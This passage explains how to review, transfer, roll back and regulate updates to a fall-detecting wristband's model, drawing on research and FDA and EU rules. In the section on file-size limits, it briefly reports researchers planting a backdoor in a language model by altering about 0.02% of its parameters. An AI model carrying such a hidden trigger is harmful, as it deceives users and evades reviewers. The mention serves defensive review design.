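| Activated candidates that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Task runs with a rule violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety difference between the two upgrade strategies is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the 60% rate of unsafe activation is a rough figure. The standard deviation of 49 points is possible only if every repetition scored either 0 or 100%, so nine of the 15 repetitions ended with an unsafe activation. An experiment with five repetitions gave 40%. Both figures depend on how many bad candidates the researchers planted. Faulty versions made up 57% of the pool, so a strategy that accepts every candidate could hardly avoid them.

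Governed upgrading also lost most of the improvement. Direct upgrading raised task success by 7.4 points over never upgrading, while governed upgrading raised it by only 1.9. Qin and colleagues say governance preserves most of the benefit, but these figures do not support that. The 5.5-point gap between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), but they treat it as a probable effect of governance and estimate that 25 to 30 repetitions would be enough to confirm or rule it out.

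Another result suggests that the process may be too strict. It caught every faulty candidate under three sets of rules, ranging from simulation to a workspace shared with people. For the same tests, the paper reports a "false accept rate" of 54 to 64%, and attributes the rise to stricter rules rejecting more candidates, including harmless ones. If the figure is the share of harmless candidates that the process rejected, more than half of the good upgrades never reached the robot.

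Of the regressions found before activation, 60% were found in the sandbox and 40% in the shadow runs. The sandbox added noise, delays and tool failures, but it missed every case in which the new version kept retrying an action under live timing. The shadow version ran in a parallel simulator because one robot arm cannot follow two sets of commands. A wristband doesn't need a simulator for this, since two versions can score the same movement.

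The researchers then disturbed skills that were already in use, with sensor noise, delayed motors, unfamiliar object positions or all of these together. Even in a simulator, rollback restored safe operation in only about 80% of attempts (the paper gives both 79.6% and 79.8%). The rate was between 78 and 82% for every disturbance.

### What each stage contributed

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what the part contributes. Qin and colleagues report these results:

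| Part removed | Faulty candidates caught | Unsafe activations | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0% | 79.6% |
| Recovery check | 70.8% | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Shadow run | 66.7% | 6.2% | 74.1% |
| Rollback | 75.0% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Monitoring after promotion | 62.5% | 10.4% | 52.1% |
| Sandbox | 58.3% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Everything except the interface and policy checks | 50.0% | 16.7% | 41.7% |

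Task success stayed between 65.8 and 67.7%, so a developer who watched only that measure would have seen little reason to keep any of these stages. Removing the sandbox increased unsafe activations more than removing any other single part. Most of the harm from removing the recovery check came later, when the robot needed to roll back.

These figures are weaker evidence than the main experiment. The researchers calculated all the rows except the first from recordings of the complete system, so those rows cannot show how the robot would have behaved without a stage. The paper reports in one place that new runs of two variants agreed to within 2 points, but elsewhere it lists independent runs of the same two as future work. The last row is also hard to explain, because that variant has no rollback either, yet its rollback success is ten times that of the variant lacking only rollback.

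They also tested how much the thresholds of the four checks matter. Loosening all of them by 10% lowered the share of faulty candidates that the checks caught from 75% to 37.5%, and tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%. Unsafe activations stayed at zero in all three cases because the later stages caught any faulty candidates that the checks missed.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their simulation. They designed the planted faults to violate the properties that their checks measure, but real training can produce faults nobody anticipated. The simulator restores an earlier state instantly, while a real arm may be holding an object or pressing against a surface when the rollback begins. Real motors also have delays that could change how a skill behaves. The study covers a single robot, not a fleet, with three simple skills and a simplified form of human approval.

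Rollback should be easier on a wristband than on a robot arm, which has to be moved to safety first. But restoring the old weights cannot undo a missed alarm.

### When an inactive candidate affects the active model

An ordinary programming mistake can break the separation between the candidate and the active model. Programs often pass a reference to a set of weights instead of duplicating them, so the "copy" may be a second name for the same memory. Every training step then changes the active model before any check has run. The sign of this mistake is that the active model's checksum changes although the log shows no promotion. Comparing the candidate with the active model would also show no difference, which might look like an excellent result.

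A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Many models standardise their inputs by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running measure of spread. Suppose the wristband's running average for peak acceleration is 10 and the spread is 5. A fall with a peak of 30 then becomes (30 − 10) / 5 = 4. After weeks of vigorous exercise, the average is 15 and the spread is 10, so the same fall becomes 1.5 and may no longer trigger an alarm. Training a candidate can also change the active model's behaviour if the two share layers that update their averages during training. If a model compares new readings with stored examples, each added example can change its answers too.

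A checksum of the weights does not detect any of these changes. The wristband can detect them by scoring a fixed set of recorded events at regular intervals, since the scores should stay identical until the next promotion. The checksum should also cover the averages, stored examples and alarm threshold. Xie treats the scaling values as part of the model. When SoftModel re-estimates its output scale, it adjusts the last layer's weights by the opposite amount, so the predictions stay the same.

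Some systems promote a candidate automatically if nobody objects within a set time, which means that an overloaded review team approves everything by default. Automatic promotion is tempting when reviewers are slow and wearers are getting 15 false alarms a day. Signs that candidates are being approved by default include promotions with no named decision-maker and a cluster of promotions exactly when the waiting period ends. A developer who is willing to release a candidate without a human decision would do better to write down the tests that the candidate must pass.

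A timeout is safer when it restores the previous state, as in the trial start, which brings back the old firmware if no confirmation arrives. Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge*, applies the same principle in an untested design for network security, where temporary blocks on a device's traffic expire. The most disruptive actions against critical devices normally need stronger evidence, a narrower scope or human confirmation. The equivalent for a wristband is a candidate that expires if nobody approves it.

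A rollback can fail if it restores only part of what changed. In Mender's voice assistant, the language model and its prompt are updated separately. The guide recommends sending a prompt only to devices with the model it was written for, but later rolling back only the model would break that match. On the wristband, restoring the old weights but keeping a new alarm threshold would produce a detector that nobody had tested.

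Restoring a backup can also undo unrelated changes. The backup for a prompt update is a copy of the whole settings file, which also names the assistant's voice. Mender's software restores the backup immediately after a failed update, so no other change can come in between. A device that restored the same file weeks later could also undo a voice update made in the meantime.

The wristband can catch both mistakes by storing each version's scores on its 100 recorded falls, which takes 400 bytes per version. After a rollback, it scores the falls again, and any difference from the stored scores means it has not fully restored the old version. It must also set aside the events that trained the faulty candidate. If 30 of them have wrong labels and stay in the training data, next month's candidate is likely to have the same fault.

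## Moving updates of different sizes between devices and reviewers

A reviewer cannot access a candidate update that exists only on a user's wristband, so either the wristband has to send data to the developer, or the developer has to send tests to the wristband and collect the results. The developer then sends approved updates to the fleet. Larger transfers take longer and use more battery, while what a reviewer can test depends on the form of the transfer.

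### What can travel

The sizes below assume that one labelled event takes 3 KB, enough for ten seconds of readings from three axes at 50 readings a second.

| What travels | Usual direction | Per wristband | Whole fleet | What a reviewer can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | To the developer | 180 KB a month | 1.8 GB a month | Any version of the model and, to some extent, the labels | Events the wristband never stored, such as missed falls |
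| Summary statistics | To the developer | Under 1 KB | Under 10 MB | Trends, such as a rise in false alarms | The events and the weights |
| Weight change (last layer) | Both | 8 KB | 80 MB | The rebuilt model, given the exact base version | The events and labels behind the change |
| Adapter | Both | 8 KB | 80 MB | The base model with the adapter attached | The events and labels behind the adapter |
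| Locally trained snapshot | To the developer | 1 MB | 10 GB | The wearer's complete model, including its running averages and alarm threshold | The events and labels behind the local training |
| Full retrained model | To the device | 1 MB | 10 GB | The complete model, before release | How well it will suit each wearer |

A full model for the fleet totals 10 GB, 125 times the 80 MB for a last-layer change. Either amount is small for a data centre, so the bottleneck is usually the wristband's link. *Integration of TinyML and LargeML* (2025), a survey, lists Bluetooth and Zigbee among the usual links for wearables. If such a link carries 20 kilobits a second in practice, the last layer takes about 3 seconds and the full model almost 7 minutes.

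Longer transfers are also more likely to fail before they finish. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) compares two update methods for devices that often run out of power. After an interruption, the method that had to collect the whole block of code again needed about 67.5 millijoules to restart the update, while the method that saved its progress needed about 2.5 millijoules.

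Summary statistics are small but useful. Each candidate's scores on the recorded falls take up 400 bytes, or 4 MB for the whole fleet. From these scores, a reviewer can find every candidate that has stopped detecting one of the falls, without receiving any weights or personal data. But the scores cannot show whether the 30 false alarms behind an update really were false alarms, so somebody has to check the raw examples.

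*Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (Davalas, Michail and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which devices send raw examples to a server and receive a retrained model. A device stores an example when its model has low confidence or when the model and its user repeatedly disagree. An expert labels the stored examples, and the server retrains the model on them and older ones. The paper also suggests that devices could send locally trained snapshots, but its experiments don't test this.

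In one experiment, three simulated drivers each passed 22,400 images of traffic signs, some distorted by poor light. The accuracy figures are averages over the whole run.

| Method | Accuracy on original kinds of image | Accuracy on new kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Training only on new images with the driver's labels | 81.2% | 61.9% |
| Retraining with expert labels, images chosen by low confidence | 95.9% | 78.6% |
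| Retraining with expert labels, images chosen by disagreement | 83.4% | 65.9% |

Both retraining methods also used labelled images from other devices. Yet the model that learned from disagreements ended up worse than one that was never updated, so expert labels do not guarantee a good update. Training only on new images worked better on an easier task, recognising malaria in blood cells, where it improved both measures.

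The system has people check the labels, but it does not test the retrained model before the devices receive it. The two accuracy measures from the experiments would make a reasonable test. If a developer rejected any retrained model that scored below the starting figure on either measure, the model in the last row would have been rejected.

### Deltas and partial updates

A retrained model doesn't have to travel whole. The developer can compare it with the version on the wristband and send a delta, a file with the position and new value of each changed weight. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) gives a formula for its size, which comes to this without the small header:

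size = share of weights changed × number of weights × (bytes per value + bytes per position)

For each changed weight in the wristband's model, a simple delta format stores the value in one byte and the position in four. A delta that changes 1% of the weights is therefore 50 KB, compared with 1 MB for the full model. At 20%, the delta is as large as the model. Storing the gap between consecutive positions instead usually takes only two bytes, which reduces the 1% delta to 30 KB.

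*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for distributing models to edge devices, claims that updating 2 to 5% of the weights saves 95 to 98% of the bandwidth. But an update must also include the positions of the changed weights, so it would save that much only if compression offset the space they take. On the wristband, a 5% update would save 75% in the simple format and 85% with positions stored as gaps.

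An exact delta saves little if training changes most of the weights, so researchers have looked for ways to send only the most important changes. In *Deep Partial Updating*, Qu, Liu and Thiele (2020) had in mind sensors that detect rockfalls in the Alps and receive new models over a slow radio link. Their server first trains all the weights, then scores each one by adding its share of the total squared movement to its share of the estimated reduction in error. A weight with 2% of the movement and 6% of the error reduction scores 0.08, so it ranks above a weight with 5% and 1%, which scores 0.06.

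The server keeps the changes with the highest scores and resets all the other weights to their old values. Because these changes were not trained alongside the old values, the server trains the chosen weights a little more before sending them. On standard image datasets, this reduced the data sent by 95.3% on average with similar accuracy.

Meta's QuickUpdate applied partial updates to recommendation models in data centres, not to edge devices. These models can reach terabytes and must be copied to hundreds of servers. Matam, Ramezani and colleagues (2024) report in *QuickUpdate* that 58% of one model changed within ten minutes, so exact deltas would not have helped much. QuickUpdate instead sends the parameters that recent training has changed most, and occasionally sends a full model. It used less than a thirteenth of the bandwidth, and its accuracy was comparable to a fully updated model's.

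The full models are needed because each partial update moves the copy in use further from the trained model. QuickUpdate also writes new weights to servers while they are answering requests, so a server can be using a mixture of old and new ones. This didn't reduce accuracy in Meta's tests, but that result doesn't justify risking the same mixture in a fall detector.

More recent work sends exact deltas for large language models. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that a single step of reinforcement learning left about 99% of the weights unchanged after rounding to 16 bits. Their deltas contain new values instead of differences, because repeatedly adding differences builds up rounding errors. For a model with 7 billion weights, the average delta was 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full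 model. *SparseRL-Sync* reports files 60 to 101 times smaller than the full model.

Both systems send updates to computers that help with training, and they compare versions only a training step or so apart, so an edge developer who releases a model every few months should expect smaller savings. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work that compared versions further apart and found that 5 to 30% of the weights had changed. At that rate, a wristband delta in the simple format would be between 250 KB and 1.5 MB, and the upper end is larger than the model itself.

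Missed updates reduce the savings further. In Miahi and Belilovsky's timings, an up-to-date computer could install the next delta in 3.9 seconds, compared with 281 seconds for a full model. One that had fallen behind needed the last full copy and nine deltas, which took 315 seconds. A wristband that has been unused for months should download the full current model instead.

Deltas can be even smaller if they don't have to be exact. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, store only whether each weight went up or down, plus a scale for each row or column. The files are several times smaller than a full 16-bit model, but the rebuilt weights only approximate the trained ones. An adapter avoids this problem because its shape is fixed, so its file doesn't need to record positions and can hold all 2,000 weights exactly in 8 KB.

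### Federated learning step by step

Federated learning, the method behind Gboard, combines many local weight changes into one model:

1. The server sends the current shared model to a group of wristbands.
2. Each wristband trains a copy on its own events.
3. Each wristband sends back the weight change and keeps the events.
4. The server averages the changes, often giving more influence to devices with more examples, and adds the average to the shared model.
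5. The server repeats the process with other groups until the model stops improving.
6. The developer tests the combined model and releases it if it passes.

Suppose three wristbands with equal numbers of events change the same weight by −0.02, −0.04 and +0.03. The average is −0.01, so the server lowers that weight by 0.01. The shared model should stay inactive on the wristbands until the last step.

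NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.edge.assessors.model_update* (2025), part of a federated learning system for edge devices, includes a function named "assess" that determines whether the job should continue. It checks whether the model has reached a set version number and whether the wait for enough devices has gone on too long. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a developer who uses this component has to add a separate test.

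The combined model is one file, so it is far easier to review than 10,000 local models. Reviewers can run it on recorded falls and on events from volunteers. The averages can still hide a problem. If a change helps most wearers but harms the few who use wheelchairs, reviewers will notice only if their test data include wheelchair users.

### Why private updates are hard to inspect

Federated learning keeps the events on the wristband, but *DisAgg* (2026) points out that even a server that follows the protocol can inspect each weight change and may be able to infer sensitive information from it. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the changes to the server.

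A simple version uses masks, which are secret numbers shared by pairs of wristbands. In each pair, one wristband adds the mask to its change and the other subtracts it. Suppose the first and second wristbands share the number 5, the first and third share 2, and the second and third share 4. Instead of −0.02, −0.04 and +0.03, they send 6.98, −1.04 and −5.97. The masks cancel in the sum, so the total is still −0.03 and the average −0.01. Real systems use very large whole numbers as masks and can handle devices that drop out.

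But the masks also hide bad updates. If the third wristband has a fault and its change is +3 instead of +0.03, the average jumps to 0.98 and the server cannot identify which wristband caused it. With unmasked changes, the server could shrink any that are too large, or it could use the median, which here would be −0.02. *SecureAFL* (2026) uses both defences, and neither works on masked changes. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a server that cannot inspect individual changes also cannot pick out malicious ones.

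Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution because they let a device prove a statement about data without revealing the data. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a system called ACORN, in which devices prove that their hidden changes stay within limits on range, length and the number of weights changed. This would stop the +3 change, but not a small change that the wristband learned from wrong labels. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* reports that no existing cryptographic scheme checks whether the training data are physically valid.

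In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), by contrast, the server receives every change unmasked and has to prove to outsiders that it combined them according to the published rule. Outsiders learn nothing about individual changes, but wearers have to trust the server with theirs. Ordinary secure aggregation with a single server hides individual changes from the server, but a corrupted server can announce any total, as *Distributed HDMM* (2025) explains.

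The wristband company could compromise by splitting the fleet into 100 groups of 100 and testing the sum of the changes from each group. It could then discard any group whose sum failed the test, but it would also lose the changes from up to 99 healthy wristbands. The company would have to choose the groups carefully, because if the server receives the sum for 100 wristbands and then for 99 of the same ones, it can calculate the change from the last one by subtraction.

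The company can also check each change on the wristband before masking it. The distance limits and the test on recorded falls work there without exposing anything to the server. This is probably the best option for a company that controls its own firmware, but it depends on the wristband running the software the company thinks it is running.

### Rules for accepting a transfer

Suppose the developer sends version 8 of the last layer to a wristband that runs version 7. The developer should send a signed manifest with the weights. This small file contains the version numbers and a cryptographic hash of the weights, a checksum that an attacker cannot practically forge. The wristband checks the signature before doing anything else.

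Secure updates are practical on small devices. *TinyML Security* (2024) reports that software for SUIT, a standard for secure updates, takes up about 55 KB, including the network and cryptographic parts. It also warns that some update systems for small devices send their files unencrypted. Anyone listening can then copy the model, even if the update is signed.

Recipients need both a signature, to confirm which model file they have, and testing, to find out how well the model behaves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA draw this distinction.

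The manifest should also contain a hash of the base version, and the wristband should refuse any change made for a different version. In federated learning, the server has the same problem with changes that arrive late. NVIDIA's component calculates a change's age from the version the device started with and the current version, and takes that age into account when combining changes.

An old update's signature remains valid, so an attacker could resend a version with a known fault. To prevent this, the wristband can store the highest serial number it has accepted and refuse any update with a lower one. The developer can still roll back to version 7, for example, by sending the same weights with a new, higher serial number and a new signature.

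The developer may also want proof of the wristband's state before sending anything. The server sends a random number, and secure hardware on the device signs it together with a measurement of the running software. The random number stops the device from reusing an old answer. This proof matters to reviewers because a model that passed its tests with one firmware version may receive differently scaled readings from another.

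Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes such a scheme for servers, in which the weights stay encrypted until the hardware has proved its state. The proof still looks valid if an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. The scheme's public test suite runs on synthetic evidence, so passing it confirms the program's logic but not the security of any particular machine. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes similar checks for edge devices, but many of these devices lack the necessary hardware.

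The device needs a list of what data it may send out. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a protected area on phones where an assistant can work with personal data, with outbound controls meant to let only the final answer out. A wristband could send test scores, false-alarm counts and masked weight changes by default, and raw events only if the wearer agrees. With a stricter list, more of the testing has to happen on the device.

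### When file size decides who reviews a change

A limit on file size can unintentionally determine which updates get reviewed. Suppose the wristband's phone app sends files under 100 KB immediately and keeps larger ones until the phone is charging on Wi-Fi. Because large files wait anyway, the company groups them into a monthly release and holds a review meeting first. An 8 KB change to the last layer goes out without that review and can reach 10,000 wristbands the same afternoon, even though it can affect every alarm.

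An engineer with an urgent fix will be tempted to make it fit under the limit, because small updates transfer much faster. In Miahi and Belilovsky's system, the small file takes 4 seconds and the large one almost 5 minutes. There seems to be no research on how often engineers do this. A full model that corrects a dangerous fault may also have to wait for the monthly meeting while minor changes go out every day.

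A harmful change can easily fit under such a limit. Help Net Security reports a controlled experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, by changing about 0.02% of a language model's parameters. The same share of the wristband's model would be 200 weights, which fit into a 1 KB delta, and a new alarm threshold takes only 4 bytes.

The company can avoid the problem by deciding which type of review an update needs before the file enters the queue. The phone app then accepts only files with a signed approval, and file size affects only the timing of the transfer. The type of review should depend on what the change could do, and for some medical devices the law sets it.

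### Testing the rebuilt model

A delta's effect depends on the model version it is applied to, so a reviewer has to apply it and test the result. Suppose a wristband sounds an alarm when a weight multiplied by an input exceeds 0.8, and a recorded fall has an input of 3. A delta lowers the weight by 0.2. If the weight was 0.5, it becomes 0.3, the score is 0.9 and the alarm still sounds. If the weight was 0.4, it becomes 0.2, the score is 0.6 and the wristband misses the fall.

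The fully trained model on the server can also be the wrong one to test, because devices may end up with different weights. Qu and colleagues return most of the weights to their old values before sending the update, and QuickUpdate leaves out many of the changes. With Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov's method, no device receives the exact weights that training produced. Sending the last layer at one byte per weight instead of four also rounds away the smallest changes.

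Checking the released 4-bit file isn't enough either, because the method of Liu and colleagues leaves it unchanged and stores the update in a separate file. In one sequence of updates, a language model lost 8.2 points on HellaSwag, a standard test of everyday reasoning, after the first task. A reviewer who compared only the hashes of the 4-bit files would have seen no change. The manifest therefore has to cover every file that affects the outputs.

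For a shared update, the reviewer should start from the exact base version and apply the exact update file that will be sent, using the same software as the wristband. After the tests, the developer signs a hash of the rebuilt weights. The wristband rebuilds the weights in an inactive slot and switches to them only if their hash matches the signed one. Miahi and Belilovsky's system makes the same comparison after every delta and downloads a full copy if the hashes differ.

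Local training makes this harder. If 10,000 wristbands have each adapted their last layer, a shared change to that layer produces 10,000 different models, even if reviewers approved the change and every local update passed its checks. The wristband can return to the anchor before installing the shared change, which gives every wearer the model reviewers tested but loses the local improvements. Otherwise, it must treat the combination as a new candidate, score the recorded falls again and send the 400 bytes of results to the developer.

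## Deciding which changes get light review and which get full review

The wristband company needs a rule that assigns each change to light or full review. The rule should keep harmful changes out of light review without filling reviewers' time with harmless ones.

### Six ways to sort a change

| Criterion | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed weights, or their distance from the anchor | Large rewrites, and slow drift if the device measures from the anchor | Small changes with large effects, such as a lower bias |
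| Training compute | Long training runs, which can teach a model new behaviour | Changes that need no training, such as a new alarm threshold |
| Version label | Changes that the developer already considers large | Changes whose effect the developer has misjudged |
| Measured change in outputs | Different behaviour on the test events, whatever caused it | Behaviour that the test events don't cover |
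| Intended use | A new purpose or a new group of users, even if no weight changes | A worse model with the same purpose |
| A list agreed in advance | Anything that nobody planned | Listed changes with weak tests |

Weights, compute and version labels describe what the developer did. They take little work to use as criteria because a company can often apply them before it tests anything. The change in outputs is closer to what matters to wearers, but the company can measure it only once the candidate model exists.

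*Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (Bensalem, Gentzen and colleagues, 2026) applies software-style version labels to models in mobile networks. The models run in O-RAN, an open design for the radio part of such a network, and adjust settings such as the direction of antenna beams. Each model has a label of the form X.Y. X increases for a substantial change, such as a new network architecture, which is usually released at fixed intervals to avoid disrupting the service. Y increases for a targeted improvement, such as a security patch or a reliability fix, which can be released at any time.

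This gives urgent fixes a fast route, but the developer chooses the label and may misjudge the effect. Bensalem and colleagues did not test whether labels predict effects. For their simulation, they assumed that a major release raises accuracy by about 2% and lowers stability by about 2%, and that a minor release changes each by about 0.1%. At those rates, 20 minor releases lower stability about as much as one major release, and all 20 can go out on the fast route.

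One update program uses a release's effects on delay, accuracy and stability to decide whether to install it. For models that must respond within 10 milliseconds, it tended to put stability ahead of accuracy and keep the old version. It updated models more readily when they had more time to respond. The right decision about a release can therefore depend on where it will run.

China's medical products regulator, the NMPA, classifies some changes by their measured effect on performance. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a new algorithm normally counts as a major change and needs a new submission. New training data for the same algorithm count as a major change only if performance has changed by a statistically significant amount since the last registration. Otherwise, the manufacturer handles the change within its own quality system.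 Each comparison is with the last registered version, so a series of minor changes cannot shift the baseline.

The weakness of this rule is that a company with less evidence can get a lighter review, because a small test set makes significant differences hard to find. Suppose the registered fall detector catches 93 of 100 recorded falls. A candidate misses nine of those but catches three that the registered detector missed, for a total of 87. A standard test for paired results gives p = 0.15, so the change counts as minor. With the same proportions among 1,000 falls, the difference would be highly significant and the change would count as major. Comparing only totals can also miss a change completely, since two models that each detect 93 of 100 falls may disagree on as many as 14 of the 100.

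A product's intended use is the purpose its developer states for it, including who will use it and where. Reviewers who check it can find changes that comparing models cannot reveal. If the wristband company starts advertising the same device to people with epilepsy, the model's weights and test scores stay the same, but a seizure may produce movements that the training data never included.

If the changes that qualify for light review are agreed and listed in advance, full review becomes the default for everything else. The list works better when its entries are specific. "Improve the model" would allow almost any change, while "retrain the last layer on confirmed false alarms, and still detect all 100 recorded falls" allows one kind of change and sets a test for it.

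### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical-device manufacturers to agree a list of changes with it in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new marketing submission, an application for permission to sell the changed device, before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

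The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as FDA's edition of December 2024, which describes them as follows:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
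- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. One of its invented examples, similar to the wristband, is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant drop in false alarms. It also sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable drop in the share of unstable patients the software detects, compared with the original device.

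The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The original is the fixed reference point, as the last registered version is under China's rule. Developers must keep the test data out of training. If a candidate fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

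A plan lets the manufacturer make the listed changes without a submission to the regulator, but the manufacturer still has to test them. A full retraining can be on the list and still need full review inside the company.

### Automatic and local updates in a plan

The description of modifications should state whether software or people put each change into use. It should also state whether every device gets the same change, which the FDA calls a global change, or different devices get different changes, which it calls local changes.

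| | Same change on every device | Different changes on different devices |
|---|---|---|
| People decide on release | A retrained fall detector for the whole fleet | A ventilator model retrained for particular hospitals |
| Software decides on release | A federated update that goes live after automatic tests | A wristband's monthly last-layer update |

In another FDA example, a ventilator's software recommends settings, and the manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition because there was too little data on them at first. Only the hospitals concerned receive the new model. The plan has to describe the local conditions that justify a local change like this. It should also include how often updates are expected, which can range from once a year or less to continuous adaptation.

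The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and recommends that manufacturers discuss them with the agency before applying. It also suggests boundaries on what an automatic update may change. The wristband already has two such boundaries, its certified box and its 1% distance limit. A complete plan would also need separate test data, pass marks and a way to monitor the devices after each update.

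The test data would be a particular problem for the wristband because it scores the same 100 recorded falls every month and the developer sees the results. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until all 100 falls pass may end up with a procedure that works for those falls and few others. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about that data.

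The FDA recommends that the device's labelling mention the plan and warn users that software updates may change performance. It also asks whether users can read about an update before installing it, or decline it. A company whose wristbands change themselves every month would have to describe the permitted range of changes, since it cannot write release notes for 10,000 different models.

### What still needs a new submission

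A change not listed in the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For example, suppose a plan allows software that analyses skin lesions to run on additional smartphones, provided their cameras meet a minimum specification and tests show equivalent results. Adding two phones that meet these conditions requires no new submission, but adding a thermographic camera requires one because the plan covers only ordinary cameras. A version for patients instead of healthcare providers also needs a new submission, since patients could misuse the result in ways the plan doesn't address.

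A manufacturer may have to make a new submission to claim a new ability for a model, even when performance on the old task stays the same. In the intensive care example, retraining leaves the false alarm and detection rates unchanged, but the manufacturer discovers that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer has to make a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

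A listed change also needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. For example, the ventilator company might be unable to obtain the reference standard named in its plan, which is the method that establishes the right answer for each case. If it uses another method, it must make a new submission, even if the retrained model performs well. Releasing a significant change outside the plan without authorisation is illegal, and the FDA can seize devices or seek a court order.

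Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too, because otherwise a manufacturer could loosen a pass mark whenever a candidate failed. Changes too minor to have ever needed a submission stay outside the plan, and the manufacturer only documents them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current guidance includes a flowchart for these decisions.

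Another rule limits drift between products. A manufacturer can often get clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device had a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan. A changed version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

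### How manufacturers use these plans

Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 30 among the 295 devices cleared in 2025, or 10%. Use may be growing, although the two counts may not cover the same devices.

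The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has used one such plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients. The update retrained a locked model, one that stays the same between releases, so the software did not learn from patients while in use.

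Published accounts of these plans don't seem to name any authorised device that learns automatically after release. One may exist, because public summaries can leave out trade secrets. But in 2019 the FDA described the AI devices it had cleared as typically locked, and *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, describes a market of more than 1,500 devices in much the same way. China does not allow medical devices to learn while in use. The wristband's monthly update would therefore be unusual in a medical device, even though the FDA's guidance could allow it.

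### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to undergo a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification, regardless of how many weights change, as one that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

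Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. To use the exception, the wristband company would have to document the limits on local training before selling the first wristband. If it later decided to let the devices train an adapter, that change would fall outside the exception, and the company would have to work out whether the adapter affects compliance.

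*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes in its documentation. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so a manufacturer has to judge the same update under two different tests.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes how the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would add change control plans to the medical rules, but a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee, and these are often difficult to foresee for a new kind of device.

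The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The EU also has a rule based on training compute, but it serves a different purpose. It determines when a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model, becomes a provider too, with duties that include documentation. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a company that uses more than 10²⁴ to modify it becomes the provider of the modified version.

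This threshold determines who has a provider's duties. A modification below it can still be unsafe, and can still count as a substantial modification to a high-risk system.

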